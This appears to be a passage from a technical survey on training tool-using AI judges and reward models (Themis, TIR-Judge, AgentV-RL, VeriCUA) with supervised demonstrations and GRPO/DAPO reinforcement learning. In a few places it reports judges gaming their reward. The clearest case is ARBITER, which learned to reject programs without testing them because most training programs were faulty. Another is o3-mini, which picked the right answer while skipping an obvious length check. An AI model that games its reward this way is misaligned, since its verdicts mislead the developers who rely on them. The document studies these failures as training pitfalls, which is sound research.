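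To adapt to new data, BayesianRouter keeps learning while the policy model trains. No correct labels exist at that stage, so the router earns more reward when the policy model's DPO loss is low. This substitute is questionable because the loss is low when the policy model already favors the answer that the reward model picked, so the router can earn reward for a wrong label that matches this preference. When Wu and Lu replayed the RewardBench 2 pairs as if they were training data, online learning raised labeling accuracy from 87.9% to 88.2%.

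### Choosing before or after the evidence

RewardAgent and BayesianRouter both choose their checkers once, before any checker has run. A router could instead run one checker first and use the result to decide what to do next. *Router-R1* (2025) draws the same distinction for systems that pick which language model should answer a question. It uses reinforcement learning to train a router that consults models over several rounds instead of committing to one at the start.

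In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) built a simple version of this routing for judging pairs of answers. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 short Python programs that score an answer on features such as structure or relevance, and kept between 8 and 21 of them for each dataset. Every pair goes to the programs first. Each program votes for an answer or abstains, and a statistical model combines the votes, giving more weight to programs that seem more reliable. If the combined vote is close to even, the pair goes to a language-model judge.

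When Huang and colleagues fitted the weights on only 5% of the validation examples, accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points on any dataset. RewardAgent's equal weights would therefore probably be easy to improve, although its checkers run on only some instructions and are harder to compare.

Across five datasets, the programs alone were right 78.1% of the time, and a 7B judge, OLMo-2, was right 75.0% of the time. Sending about a third of the pairs to OLMo-2 raised accuracy to 80.0%, better than either alone. Gemma 3 12B, a stronger judge, scored 87.4% by itself, and accuracy rose steadily as it received more of the pairs, so routing saved time but lowered accuracy.

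Huang and colleagues also trained a router to make the same decision from the text, before any program had voted. They labeled each example by whether the programs had gotten it right. With 2,170 examples, the router was barely better than random. With 78,930, it nearly matched the rule based on split votes, which needs no routing labels. The results of the first checks were evidently a much easier signal to use than the text.

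Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to choose checks in this way. The judge evaluates computer-use agents, which operate software by clicking and typing. It only decides what to check, and a second model, the probe, opens the software and inspects it. Wang and colleagues did not train the probe.

The judge turns the task into a list of conditions and marks each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved, based on the agent's actions and last screenshots. If any condition is violated, the verdict is failure. If none is violated but some are unresolved, the judge sends only those to the probe, then updates the list with the results. It can call the probe at most twice.

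In one case, the agent was supposed to put notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4, prompted to act as the judge, requested a slide-by-slide comparison, and the probe kept scrolling without reaching an answer. The trained judge directed the probe to look for a slide without notes, and the check ended when the probe found one. In another case, the judge had to determine whether the agent had disabled a setting called Presenter Console. The trained judge's request named the menu containing the setting, and the probe needed two steps. When a request left out the location, the probe searched for nine steps and failed.

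On desktop tasks, the trained judge agreed with the true outcome 74.1% of the time without the probe and 82.0% with two rounds of probing available. Most of the gain came from the first round. Before training, the same model scored only 73.7% with both rounds available, so the probe helped little without good requests. Replacing the 35B probe with a 4B one hardly changed agreement, which was 82.1%.

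The trained judge scored 74.1% on average across desktop, phone and web tasks, against 68.7% for GPT-5.4 with worked examples in its prompt. The two were almost level on desktop tasks, at 82.0% and 81.4%, so a developer who only needs to judge desktop work could get nearly the same accuracy by prompting GPT-5.4 this way. The trained judge would still be cheaper to run on those tasks because its probe used less than half as many tokens.

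None of these experiments compares a router that chooses once with one that chooses repeatedly from the same set of checkers. VeriCUA's second round contributed little, which suggests that choosing again may have only a modest advantage, at least when the first request is good. Choosing again also takes longer because each check has to wait for the one before, whereas RewardAgent could run both of its checks at the same time. Running them together is probably better for a word limit and a disputed date, since neither result affects whether the other check is worth running. Running checks one at a time makes more sense when they are slow and a single failure can settle the verdict, as with the missing slide notes.

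## Teaching tool calls from demonstrations

The most direct way to teach a judge when and how to call tools is to show it examples. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect complete trajectories and train the judge to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. The judge copies whatever habits the examples contain, so the hardest part is producing and choosing good ones.

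### How Themis learns

Li and colleagues introduced this approach for reward models with Themis, which they released in 2023 and published at the ICLR conference in 2024. They built it from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. Themis reads a question and one answer, then goes through five stages: thought, action, observation, rationale and reward.

In one example, Themis scores an answer to a word problem about Karlee, who gives each of two friends a fifth of her 100 grapes and 60 strawberries. The answer gives 60 − (2 × 12) as 34 instead of 36. In the thought stage, Themis writes that it needs the calculator. The action is a calculator call listing all six equations from the answer. The calculator returns an observation that one of them is wrong. Themis then writes a rationale, which sums up what the evidence means for the answer, and produces a score.

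The training loss combines the ranking of answers with the imitation of trajectories:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{RM} + \alpha\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{tool}(t)} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{observation}(t)}\big) + \omega\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}\Big)$$

L_RM is the pairwise ranking loss, and T is the number of tool calls. The other three terms are next-token losses on the calls, the observations and the rationale. Each sums the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token in the demonstration. A token given probability 0.9 adds 0.105, and one given probability 0.1 adds 2.303. Li and colleagues set α to 1, and set β and ω to 0 or 1 to turn their terms off or on. Setting α to 0 leaves an ordinary scalar reward model, which was their baseline.

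Themis learns by imitation which tool calls to make. The ranking loss gives no direct feedback on those choices, because the trajectory already exists during training, but it can improve how Themis turns evidence into a score.

### The TARA dataset

The demonstrations come from TARA, a dataset that Li and colleagues built for this purpose. It has 13,604 training items and 1,469 test items, each with a question, a right answer and a wrong answer. The items cover seven tools, and an eighth category uses the calendar and weather tools in sequence, for example to find the weather in a city some number of days after a given date.

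For questions that came with only a right answer, GPT-4 wrote a wrong one intended to be hard to tell apart from it. GPT-4 then read a question and an answer and wrote the thought and the tool call. People ran the tool and recorded the result. Finally, GPT-4 read everything so far and wrote the rationale.

For the calendar and weather categories, Li and colleagues filled in templates with cities and dates from short lists. They took the right answers from the tools and altered them to get wrong ones.

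The Themis team then removed trajectories that had an invalid format, more than three steps, no relevant tool call, or a result that failed to parse. They also made GPT-4's wrong answers match the right ones in punctuation, spacing and sentence structure, so that a model couldn't tell them apart by appearance. During training, they blanked out a random 1% of the observations to prepare Themis for tools that fail.

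TARA makes the choice of tool fairly easy. Each category has its own source of questions, and a question about the weather in Sydney on a certain date can only call for one tool. The main exception is Google and Wikipedia search, which overlap and together account for more than two-thirds of the training items.

### What the tools added

The table shows how often each model scored the right answer above the wrong one after training on all the tools together. The baseline is also Vicuna-7B, trained on the same pairs without tools. (Li and colleagues list 166 calendar test items, but their total and their percentages fit 106.)

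| Category | Source of wrong answers | Test items | Baseline | Themis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | GPT-4 | 154 | 94.16 | 98.05 |
| Translator | GPT-4 | 300 | 33.67 | 90.91 |
| Wikipedia search | GPT-4 | 284 | 92.61 | 93.31 |
| Code | a code model | 189 | 88.36 | 99.47 |
| Calendar | altered right answers | 106 | 83.96 | 100.00 |
| Weather | altered right answers | 158 | 83.54 | 100.00 |
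| Calendar and weather | altered right answers | 144 | 81.25 | 99.31 |
| Google search | existing dataset | 134 | 72.39 | 64.92 |
| All items | | 1,469 | 75.63 | 93.31 |

The average rose by 17.7 points, or about 260 items, and translation accounts for about 172 of them. Without translation, the gain would be 7.5 points.

The baseline's translation score is strange because it is below the 50% that guessing would give. Something in the pairs pushed the baseline toward the wrong answers, even though its training data included 1,682 translation items. When trained on those items alone, it still scored only 34.33%. If the baseline had guessed on translation, the average gain would have been about 14 points.

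For another 90 or so items, from code, calendar, weather and the combined category, the tool provides much the same information that determined the labels. For instance, the weather tool supplied the right answers, and the wrong programs all fail the tests that come with the question. The results show that Themis can look something up and compare it with an answer. This is useful, but a judge rarely has a tool that can supply the correct answer.

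Google search is the most realistic category, since its questions and answer pairs come from WebGPT Comparisons, an existing preference dataset. Themis got about ten fewer of the category's 134 test items right than the baseline did. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to overlapping topics in the data, much of which comes from Reddit, but with so few test items it could also be partly chance. When they trained a separate model for each tool, Themis beat the baseline on Google search, 76.12% to 65.13%.

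They also ran a larger test on about 2,400 WebGPT pairs, after adding ordinary preference data to TARA. Themis scored 69.53% and the baseline 66.68%. This gain of about three points is probably a better guide to what search adds on ordinary questions than the results of either smaller test.

The training method also mattered. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, the 7B Themis averaged only 82.57%. Its score on Google search fell to 46.26%, slightly worse than guessing.

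### Could GPT-4's wrong answers inflate the gains?

GPT-4 generated the incorrect answers in three categories, and its writing may contain patterns that distinguish them from the correct ones. If so, a model could score well without checking anything.

The calculator results suggest that this happened. BERT-Large, an older language model with 340 million parameters, ranked 94.16% of the calculator pairs correctly without a calculator. A model that small is very unlikely to follow several steps of arithmetic, so it had probably found a pattern in the wrong answers that remained after their formats were matched.

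Such patterns don't necessarily inflate the gain from tools, because the baseline can learn them too. On the calculator and Wikipedia items, the baseline already scored above 92%, and Themis got only about eight more items right in total. GPT-4's wrong answers seem to have made these categories too easy to measure how much the tools can help. Themis's high scores are therefore poor evidence that it checks arithmetic or facts well, but if anything, the patterns probably reduced the measured gain.

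The translation results are harder to interpret. A misleading pattern in the pairs could explain why the baseline did worse than chance. If so, the wrong answers inflated the gain by making the baseline look worse than it should. Themis might also have benefited from patterns that only became visible after translation. The scores alone can't distinguish these effects from real help with other languages.

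Before training, developers can test whether surface features give away the wrong answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) describes two checks for wrong answers written by a model. One trains a simple classifier on style features alone, which should do no better than guessing. The other paraphrases the answers and tests whether reward models still prefer the same ones. Even data without deliberately written wrong answers may need these checks. *UNMASK* (2026) lists surface patterns in preference data for math, where the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" multiplied the odds that a response was preferred by 22.7.

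### Keeping trajectories with the right verdict

None of TARA's filters tests whether a trajectory leads to the right verdict. Later developers made this the main test by using rejection sampling. They had a model judge labeled pairs with live tools, so people no longer needed to run the tools, and then kept the trajectories whose verdict matched the label.

Xu and colleagues used demonstrations to train TIR-Judge-Distill, one of two versions of their judge. The teacher, Gemini-2.5-Flash with code execution, judged the training prompts. They kept about 10,000 trajectories with correct verdicts, fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3 models on them for one pass, and then trained the models further with reinforcement learning.

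The other version, TIR-Judge-Zero, has no teacher. Xu and colleagues first trained it with reinforcement learning, then had it write four trajectories for each prompt. They discarded any with a wrong verdict, a format error or an interpreter error, and kept at most one per prompt, preferring the shortest or the one with the fewest tool calls. They fine-tuned the original Qwen3 model on this set, ran reinforcement learning again, and repeated the cycle.

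The teacher's examples were optional. In pairwise judging at 8B, the Zero model, trained without them, scored 2.7 points higher than the Distill model on PPE but 5.4 points lower on IFBench. At 4B, Zero led by five points on PPE. The Distill model also made more syntax errors in its code (3.65% against 1.20%), perhaps because Zero was trained on code it could already write.

These scores all include the effect of reinforcement learning. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own filtered trajectories without reinforcement learning afterward, the gains were modest.

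In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar filter for a judge that checks math solutions. They sampled eight solutions per problem and dropped problems where all eight were right or all eight were wrong. A language model then checked each solution either forward, testing whether each step followed from the ones before, or backward, starting from the final answer and testing whether the problem's conditions supported it. In both cases, the model made a plan, worked through it with up to three Python calls, and ended with "true" or "false".

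Zhang, Fu and colleagues kept trajectories whose verdict matched the known correctness of the solution, whether the solution was right or wrong. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 15,000 of these trajectories, then trained it with reinforcement learning on another 50,000 examples.

This judge improved more from learning a procedure for checking solutions than from using Python. When it chose among 128 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of competition problems, its choice was correct 79.0% of the time with Python and 77.4% without it. The original Qwen3-4B scored 72.4%. On questions from China's college entrance exam, the three scores were 57.4%, 55.1% and 51.9%, in the same order.

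### Training on tool output or masking it

Li and colleagues trained Themis to predict observations as well as its own text, which raised its average from 90.90 to 93.31. Both Xu and colleagues and AgentV-RL instead left observations out of the loss, which is called masking.

A formula from Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, covers both choices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda} = -\,\frac{\sum_{i\in A}\log p(y_i\mid y_{<i}) + \lambda\sum_{i\in O}\log p(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{|A| + \lambda|O|}$$

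A is the set of tokens that the model should learn to write, and O is the set that the tool returned. In the letter-counting example, A contains the plan, the script and the verdict, and O contains the printed counts. With λ at 0, the judge isn't trained to predict the counts. With λ at 1, the counts are weighted the same as the judge's own tokens, as in Themis when β is 1. Either way, the tool's output stays in the context, so the judge can still base its verdict on it.

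The usual argument for masking tool outputs is that a judge shouldn't memorize them. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on training models to query databases, explains that a model that learns to predict query results learns the rows of one particular database instead of how to inspect any database.

Masking matters even more in reinforcement learning, which makes the tokens in successful trajectories more likely. The model didn't generate the tool's output, so it shouldn't get credit or blame for it. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, because training on tool output there is just more text prediction, which may or may not help. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, treats masking as a firm rule for both kinds of training. It recommends building the mask as the trajectory grows and checking in code that the mask is the same length as the text and leaves some tokens to train on.

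In the version of Themis trained on all tools, training on observations raised accuracy in the combined calendar and weather category from 73.51% to 99.31%. The small differences in the other categories roughly cancel out. When Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each tool, training on observations also helped in the Google and Wikipedia categories.

Only the combined category requires Themis to copy a result from one tool into a call to another. Practice predicting dates may have helped it copy the right date. Memorization is also possible, since the training and test questions draw on the same short lists of cities and dates. A test with new cities and dates would help separate the two explanations.

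Zhang, Makhija and colleagues ran a more careful comparison, though they tested agents that work in a computer terminal rather than judges. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with and without masking on 50,000 trajectories, in which about 45% of the tokens were terminal output. They then trained all the models with the same reinforcement learning, with observations masked. The table shows success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks. In the last column, a task counts as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

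| Model and training on observations | One attempt, before RL | One attempt, after RL | 16 attempts, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, masked | 4.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| 4B, not masked | 4.4 | 7.2 | 19.1 |
| 8B, masked | 9.2 | 12.3 | 23.6 |
| 8B, not masked | 7.9 | 11.0 | 27.0 |

Fine-tuning on observations had no clear benefit until reinforcement learning began. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues found that masking observations during training left the model worse at predicting terminal output than before, and they think that knowing what a command will do helps the model explore. Their 8B model became more varied but slightly less reliable on a single attempt. For a judge, the added variety doesn't make up for the lost reliability, because a judge usually gives one verdict per pair.

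Masking therefore looks like the better default for judges, especially those that search the web, because search results change and the judge can't predict them. Training on observations might be worth trying for a judge that runs Python, because a script's output follows from its code, but it should be limited to the supervised stage.

### Learning when not to call

A judge trained only on TARA will probably learn to call a tool every time, because the filters removed all examples of finishing without a call. Li and colleagues write that a mix of tool and non-tool data should teach a reward model when to call a tool, but every category in TARA has a tool.

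Some filters favor tool use even more strongly. *WebWatcher* (2025), which trains an agent to research questions about images, discards trajectories with fewer than three tool calls. This makes sense if every question needs several searches, but a judge also has to handle simple cases, so the same filter would teach it to make needless calls.

Xu and colleagues included examples of not calling tools. Their filter for TIR-Judge-Zero keeps only trajectories with full reward, and on safety and general helpfulness prompts, a trajectory can't earn full reward if it uses a tool. These prompts make up about 19% of the training examples. The judge learns to decide by type of prompt, which works for condolence notes but could fail on a chat request with a strict word limit.

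Another problem with copying a stronger model is that it can do without tool calls that a weaker one needs. *ToolVision* (2026) notes that a small model may need a text-reading tool for a question that a stronger model answers directly. Similarly, Gemini might check a short calculation without a tool, and Qwen3-8B would then learn to skip a call it needs. The filter wouldn't remove this demonstration, because Gemini's verdict was right.

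Conversely, the teacher may make calls that the student doesn't need. *AdaVDR* (2026), a system for research on videos, removes such calls from successful trajectories. It has the student model try to reach the same result without a chain of calls, and removes the chain if the student succeeds. Otherwise, it tests the calls in the chain one by one.

A judge's developers could do the same, but they would need several attempts per pair. There are only two possible verdicts, so a student model guessing at random will match the right one half the time.

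### What a correct verdict can hide

The same problem affects any filter that checks only verdicts. With Python, Gemini-2.5-Flash was right on 78% of PPE pairs. If a judge with that accuracy either works out the answer or guesses at random, it guesses on 44% of pairs and gets half of those right. Lucky guesses would then make up 22 of every 78 trajectories that pass the filter, or 28%. The true share may be lower, because real mistakes aren't all coin flips. Under the same assumption, requiring two independent trajectories to reach the right verdict would reduce the 28% to about 16%.

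A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared how two OpenAI models judged a pair of answers to a request for ads of at most 100 characters. Both models correctly chose answer B. The larger model, o3, noted that A broke the limit and left out the product's name. o3-mini praised B's emoji and its heading, which described the ads as under 100 characters, apparently without checking their length. o3 gave three of the four reasons that human experts had given, and o3-mini gave none.

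Across the whole test, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini matched human reasons only about half as often as the other model. Filtering by verdict alone would keep both judgments of the ads, even though one skipped an obvious length check. *Judging the Justification* (2026) gives a similar case in which two judgments choose the right response, but one accepts a wrong conversion in the rejected response.

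A tool call doesn't show that a verdict is right either, even if it runs without error. In AgentV-RL, the judge made an average of 1.60 calls when its verdict was right and 1.34 when it was wrong, and 88.2% and 87.3% of those calls, respectively, ran successfully. The judge may have made slightly more calls when it was right because they help, or only because some problems are easier to check with Python.

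Experiments with agents that work with images suggest that many tool calls make no difference. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) compares such an agent with a version that has no tools, and finds that most tool calls are made on questions the version without tools already gets right. *ToolGate* (2026) tests this more directly by having the agent answer just before and just after each call. Most calls left the answer unchanged, and the rest corrected it about as often as they made it wrong. Judging text may be different, but the same test would work on a judge's trajectories.

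Filtering demonstrations by whether their tool calls helped can improve what a model learns. *OpenVisTool* (2026) compares a model trained on trajectories whose calls helped with one trained on trajectories selected only for ending correctly. An untrained model, Qwen3.5-9B, then received each model's calls and observations, but not its reasoning or answers. The calls and observations from both models helped, but those from the model trained on useful calls helped more. Running the same test on a judge would show whether the evidence it gathers is good enough for another model to reach the right verdict.

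Developers can keep a trajectory that contains a bad call. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) recommends deciding step by step what a model should imitate, and leaving real errors in the context without training on them. A judge's developers could do this with the mask they already use for observations. If the judge wrote a faulty script, read the error message and fixed the script, they could mask the faulty version and train only on the repair.

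## Reinforcement learning from correct verdicts

A judge trained on demonstrations copies tool calls that another model or an earlier version of itself made. In reinforcement learning, the judge tries its own calls, and training favors the ones that tend to lead to a correct verdict. Developers only have to label which answer is better, without marking the tool calls as good or bad.

### One training step

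In the letter-counting pair, for example, answer A is better because B contains a lower-case word. Suppose the judge assesses this pair eight times, with some randomness in its sampling so that the trajectories differ. (The outcomes here are invented.) In five trajectories, the judge writes a script, and the interpreter runs it and returns the result. Four of the scripts test for capitals and lead the judge to pick A. The fifth only counts Os and leads it to pick B. In the other three, the judge counts by eye and picks A once and B twice.

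A simple program compares each verdict with the label and gives a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), then compares each trajectory with the others in its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

R_i is the reward of trajectory i, G is the group size, and the result is the trajectory's advantage. Here five of the eight trajectories are correct, so the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each correct trajectory gets an advantage of +0.77 and each incorrect one gets −1.29.

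Finally, the update makes every token the judge wrote more likely in trajectories with correct verdicts and less likely in those with incorrect verdicts. It masks the interpreter's output.

The judge that counted by eye and happened to pick A gets the same advantage, +0.77, as the judges that checked properly. But the five trajectories with a script average +0.36 and the three without one average −0.60, so the update favors writing a script. It also favors scripts that test for capitals over the one that doesn't. Over thousands of pairs, lucky and unlucky guesses mostly cancel out, and the judge learns when to call Python and what code to run.

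Rewarding correct verdicts doesn't discourage tool calls that make no difference to the verdict. If running a script doesn't change how often the judge picks the warmer of two condolence notes, trajectories with and without the script have the same average advantage. And because each trajectory has only one advantage, a pointless second call gets as much credit as the first call that determined the verdict.

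PPO, the older algorithm, usually gets its advantages from a value model, a second network that predicts the final reward from each point in the text. *DeepSeekMath* drops the value model because it is typically about as large as the model in training and is hard to make accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the end. GRPO instead samples several trajectories per prompt and uses the group's average reward. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 per prompt. TIR-Judge and AgentV-RL sampled eight, which takes less compute but makes each average noisier.

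### What DAPO changes

A single batch shouldn't change the judge too much. GRPO therefore tracks a ratio ρ for each token, which is the token's probability under the updated judge divided by its probability when the judge sampled it. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, modifies GRPO and maximizes this average over trajectories τ_i:

$$\mathcal{J} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i}|\tau_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|\tau_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}\big(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}\big)\hat{A}_i\Big)$$

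The clip function keeps the ratio between two limits. Once a token in a successful trajectory has become 1 + ε_high times as likely, raising its probability further no longer increases the objective.

GRPO limits increases and decreases in a token's probability with the same ε, commonly 0.2. This hardly restricts a token at 0.9, but a token at 0.01 can only reach 0.012. DAPO raises the ε for increases to 0.28, and Xu and colleagues used 0.3 for TIR-Judge. The higher ε could matter a good deal for tool use, because a model that rarely writes code gives a low probability to the marker that opens a script. If every round raised that probability to its limit, going from 0.01 to 0.5 would take 22 rounds with ε at 0.2 and 15 with ε at 0.3.

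DAPO also gives every token in the group equal weight. GRPO averages within each trajectory first, so a token in a 2,000-token trajectory counts a tenth as much as a token in a 200-token one, and long, rambling failures get only a weak penalty per token. DAPO also adds a length penalty that grows as an answer approaches the length limit, and drops GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model.

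Its remaining change, dynamic sampling, deals with groups in which every trajectory earns the same reward. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Such a group doesn't change the model but takes up space in the batch, so the update rests on fewer prompts and is noisier. Dynamic sampling discards these groups and keeps drawing new prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups.

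Qwen2.5-32B scored 30% on the AIME 2024 math competition when trained with plain GRPO and 50% with the full DAPO method. The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came from the last change, dynamic sampling. But the researchers added the changes one after another, so the gain from each may depend on the order.

The training of both judges combines these methods. Xu and colleagues used DAPO but kept a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. For AgentV-RL, Zhang, Fu and colleagues used GRPO, including its averaging within trajectories, and added DAPO's dynamic sampling.

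### What the filter keeps and what it drops

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) points out that dynamic sampling takes extra computation, because the discarded trajectories still have to be generated. With groups of eight, a judge that is right 90% of the time on a pair will get every verdict right in 43% of its groups, and the filter discards those groups, so the waste grows as the judge improves. For a tool-calling judge, the waste includes the tool runs. *DAPO* nevertheless reports reaching the same accuracy sooner with the filter, and *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) describes a sampling method that made DAPO training about 53% more efficient.

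The filter works less well when the model in training is a judge. DAPO used math problems with whole-number answers, where a model that has no idea will almost always be wrong eight times out of eight, so the filter removes the problem. A judge choosing between two answers is right half the time by guessing, so eight guesses will all agree or all disagree with the label in only 2 of 256 cases. A pair that is far too hard will therefore nearly always pass the filter, and the update will reward the trajectories that were correct by luck.

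This is less of a problem in listwise judging. With one good answer and three bad ones, a guess is correct only a quarter of the time, so a correct verdict is better evidence that the judge did something useful.

The filter also drops pairs that the judge consistently gets wrong. Some of these are the pairs the judge most needs to learn from, but it has no successful trajectory for them yet. Others are mislabeled, so dropping them helps.

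### When guessing beats checking

A reward for correct verdicts can also teach a judge to stop using its tools if one verdict is right much more often than the other. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in *Beyond the Verdict* while training ARBITER, a judge that decides whether a program solves a competitive programming problem. ARBITER can write its own tests and run them in an isolated sandbox, but it can't see the official tests or a reference solution.

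Of the 20,000 programs in the training set, 85% were faulty. In a trial run, Deng and colleagues trained the judge with GRPO, rewarding only correct verdicts. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. Average tool calls per trajectory fell from 4.9 to less than one, and the share of trajectories without any call rose from 45% to more than 70%. The judge was apparently learning to reject programs without testing them, which is correct for 85% of the training set.

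A simplified calculation shows how strongly training can favor rejection. Suppose a judge rejects in seven of eight trajectories, regardless of the program. The single acceptance gets an advantage of −2.65 on a faulty program and +2.65 on a correct one. If 85% of programs are faulty, the average advantage of an acceptance is −1.85, so training quickly makes acceptance rarer. Once the judge rejects every time, all the trajectories in a group get the same reward and every advantage is zero. Training can't reverse this afterward, even on correct programs, where all eight verdicts are wrong.

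Deng and colleagues responded by giving most of the reward for a rejection only when the judge also supplied an input that broke the program. Balancing the labels might also have helped, though they don't report trying it. Pairwise judging is easy to balance by putting the better answer first in half the pairs, so that always choosing the first answer earns no more than guessing at random. Balancing takes more care for judges that mark single answers as right or wrong, such as ARBITER and AgentV-RL.

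### The pairs behind TIR-Judge

Xu and colleagues released TIR-Judge in October 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026. They trained it on 26,361 items, most of them pairs, from tasks where Python can help and tasks where it can't.

| Type of prompt | Pointwise | Pairwise | Listwise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 3,750 | 3,750 | 536 | 8,036 |
| Code | 3,000 | 3,000 | 472 | 6,472 |
| General reasoning | 1,700 | 1,700 | 190 | 3,590 |
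| Checkable instructions | 1,500 | 1,500 | 263 | 3,263 |
| Safety | 500 | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Helpfulness | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Total | 12,450 | 12,450 | 1,461 | 26,361 |

The chat, safety and code pairs come from existing preference datasets. From one of these, HelpSteer3, Xu and colleagues kept only pairs in which the annotators clearly preferred one answer. They built most of the math and reasoning pairs themselves, by having four open models answer questions with known solutions and pairing right answers with wrong ones. They did the same for instructions that a program can check. These labels are easy to produce and fairly reliable, but they cover only the final result, so an answer that reaches the right number through bad reasoning still counts as the better one.

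The mix matters, as Xu and colleagues found that training on chat or reasoning alone carried over poorly to other tasks.

In pairwise and listwise judging, the judge earns the correctness reward by naming the best answer. In pointwise judging, a single score can't be right or wrong by itself, so the judge scores two answers separately and earns the reward only if the better one scores higher. A tie earns nothing in training. Full reward also depends on the output format and on clean, limited tool use.

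When a script fails, the judge sees only the last line of the error message, which usually identifies the problem. This keeps long error reports from filling the context.

### Training without a teacher

TIR-Judge-Zero, the version trained without a teacher, alternates between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on its own filtered trajectories. Each cycle restarts from the original Qwen3 model, so only those trajectories carry over. This may prevent unwanted behaviors from building up across cycles, although Xu and colleagues didn't test that separately.

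They tested the judge after the first round of reinforcement learning and after one and two full cycles, choosing checkpoints by their accuracy on held-out prompts. The first round brought a large gain and the later cycles added to it. Some of the later improvement may simply come from longer training. For the 8B model, the whole process took 29 hours on eight H100 GPUs, including 23 hours of reinforcement learning.

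The next table shows pairwise accuracy on the checkable part of PPE, for Qwen3 with Python before training and for TIR-Judge-Zero.

| Part of PPE | 4B, untrained | 4B, trained | 8B, untrained | 8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 63.5 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 76.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 35.9 | 61.7 | 56.0 | 58.5 |
| Math (MATH) | 83.3 | 93.3 | 85.2 | 94.0 |
| Programming (MBPP-Plus) | 58.9 | 67.3 | 54.3 | 68.8 |
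| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 62.3 | 84.5 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| Average | 60.8 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 75.7 |

Training raised the 4B model's score with Python from 60.8 to 76.3. Python had barely helped before training, when the model scored 60.4 with text alone. The trained model scored slightly higher than RRM-32B (75.3), a text-only judge eight times its size, though RRM-32B still scored higher on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

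Part of the 15.5-point average gain seems to come from fixing a fault in the untrained 4B model. That model scored 35.9% on the science questions, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and did just as badly without Python. Either something made it prefer wrong answers or it often failed to give a usable verdict. If it had started at 50% on those questions, the average gain would have been about 12.7 points, which is still large but closer to the 8B model's ten-point gain.

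The 8B results are easier to interpret. That model gained 20 points on checkable instructions, 14.5 on programming and 8.8 on math, all areas where a script can test something directly. It gained much less on the two knowledge sets. One would expect this pattern if the judge had learned to use Python well.

TIR-Judge also did well in listwise judging, even though only about 6% of its training items had that format. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four answers, the 8B Zero version averaged 73.4, compared with 76.5 for Claude Opus 4. It scored higher than Opus on math (84.1 to 74.9) but much lower on factual accuracy (64.8 to 82.7), where a Python interpreter can't supply facts that a small model never learned.

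Xu and colleagues also used the judge to pick the best of 16 answers to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. Qwen-2.5-32B solved 3 problems with a single attempt and 4 by majority vote. Comparing its answers in pairs, the 8B TIR-Judge picked a correct one for 13 problems, while the text-only RRM-7B did so for 8. The stronger Qwen-3-32B, in thinking mode, solved 24 with a single attempt, 25 with either judge, and 26 by majority vote. A judge this size seems to help mainly on problems that the policy model solves only occasionally.

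### With or without a teacher

Xu and colleagues trained the Distill version on Gemini-2.5-Flash's trajectories before reinforcement learning. These are the pairwise results for both versions. CodeJudgeBench tests judges on code.

| Benchmark | 4B Zero | 4B Distill | 8B Zero | 8B Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | 76.3 | 71.3 | 75.7 | 73.0 |
| IFBench | 70.3 | 73.7 | 68.9 | 74.3 |
| CodeJudgeBench | 70.8 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 70.0 |
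| RewardBench | 86.7 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 87.9 |
| RM-Bench | 80.8 | 78.0 | 83.7 | 82.2 |
| JudgeBench | 73.7 | 70.5 | 72.0 | 72.6 |

Averaged over the six benchmarks, Zero leads Distill by 1.3 points at 4B and trails it by 0.2 at 8B. The two are about even, which is a good result for a judge with no teacher. However, the 8B Zero model had 23 hours of reinforcement learning and the Distill model had 8.5, so more training might have improved Distill too.

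The teacher helped most where it was far ahead of the student. On RewardBench's safety pairs, Gemini with Python scored 96.5 and the untrained 4B model scored 80.9. After training, the Distill version scored 88.9, while Zero scored 78.2, below the untrained model. On PPE's math pairs, Gemini scored 87.5, only about four points above the untrained model. Zero reached 93.3 and Distill 88.7, so copying the teacher may have held the student back. Xu and colleagues recommend using a teacher for abilities the student clearly lacks, and Zero when there is no better model to copy or when privacy rules out an outside one.

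### The same training without code

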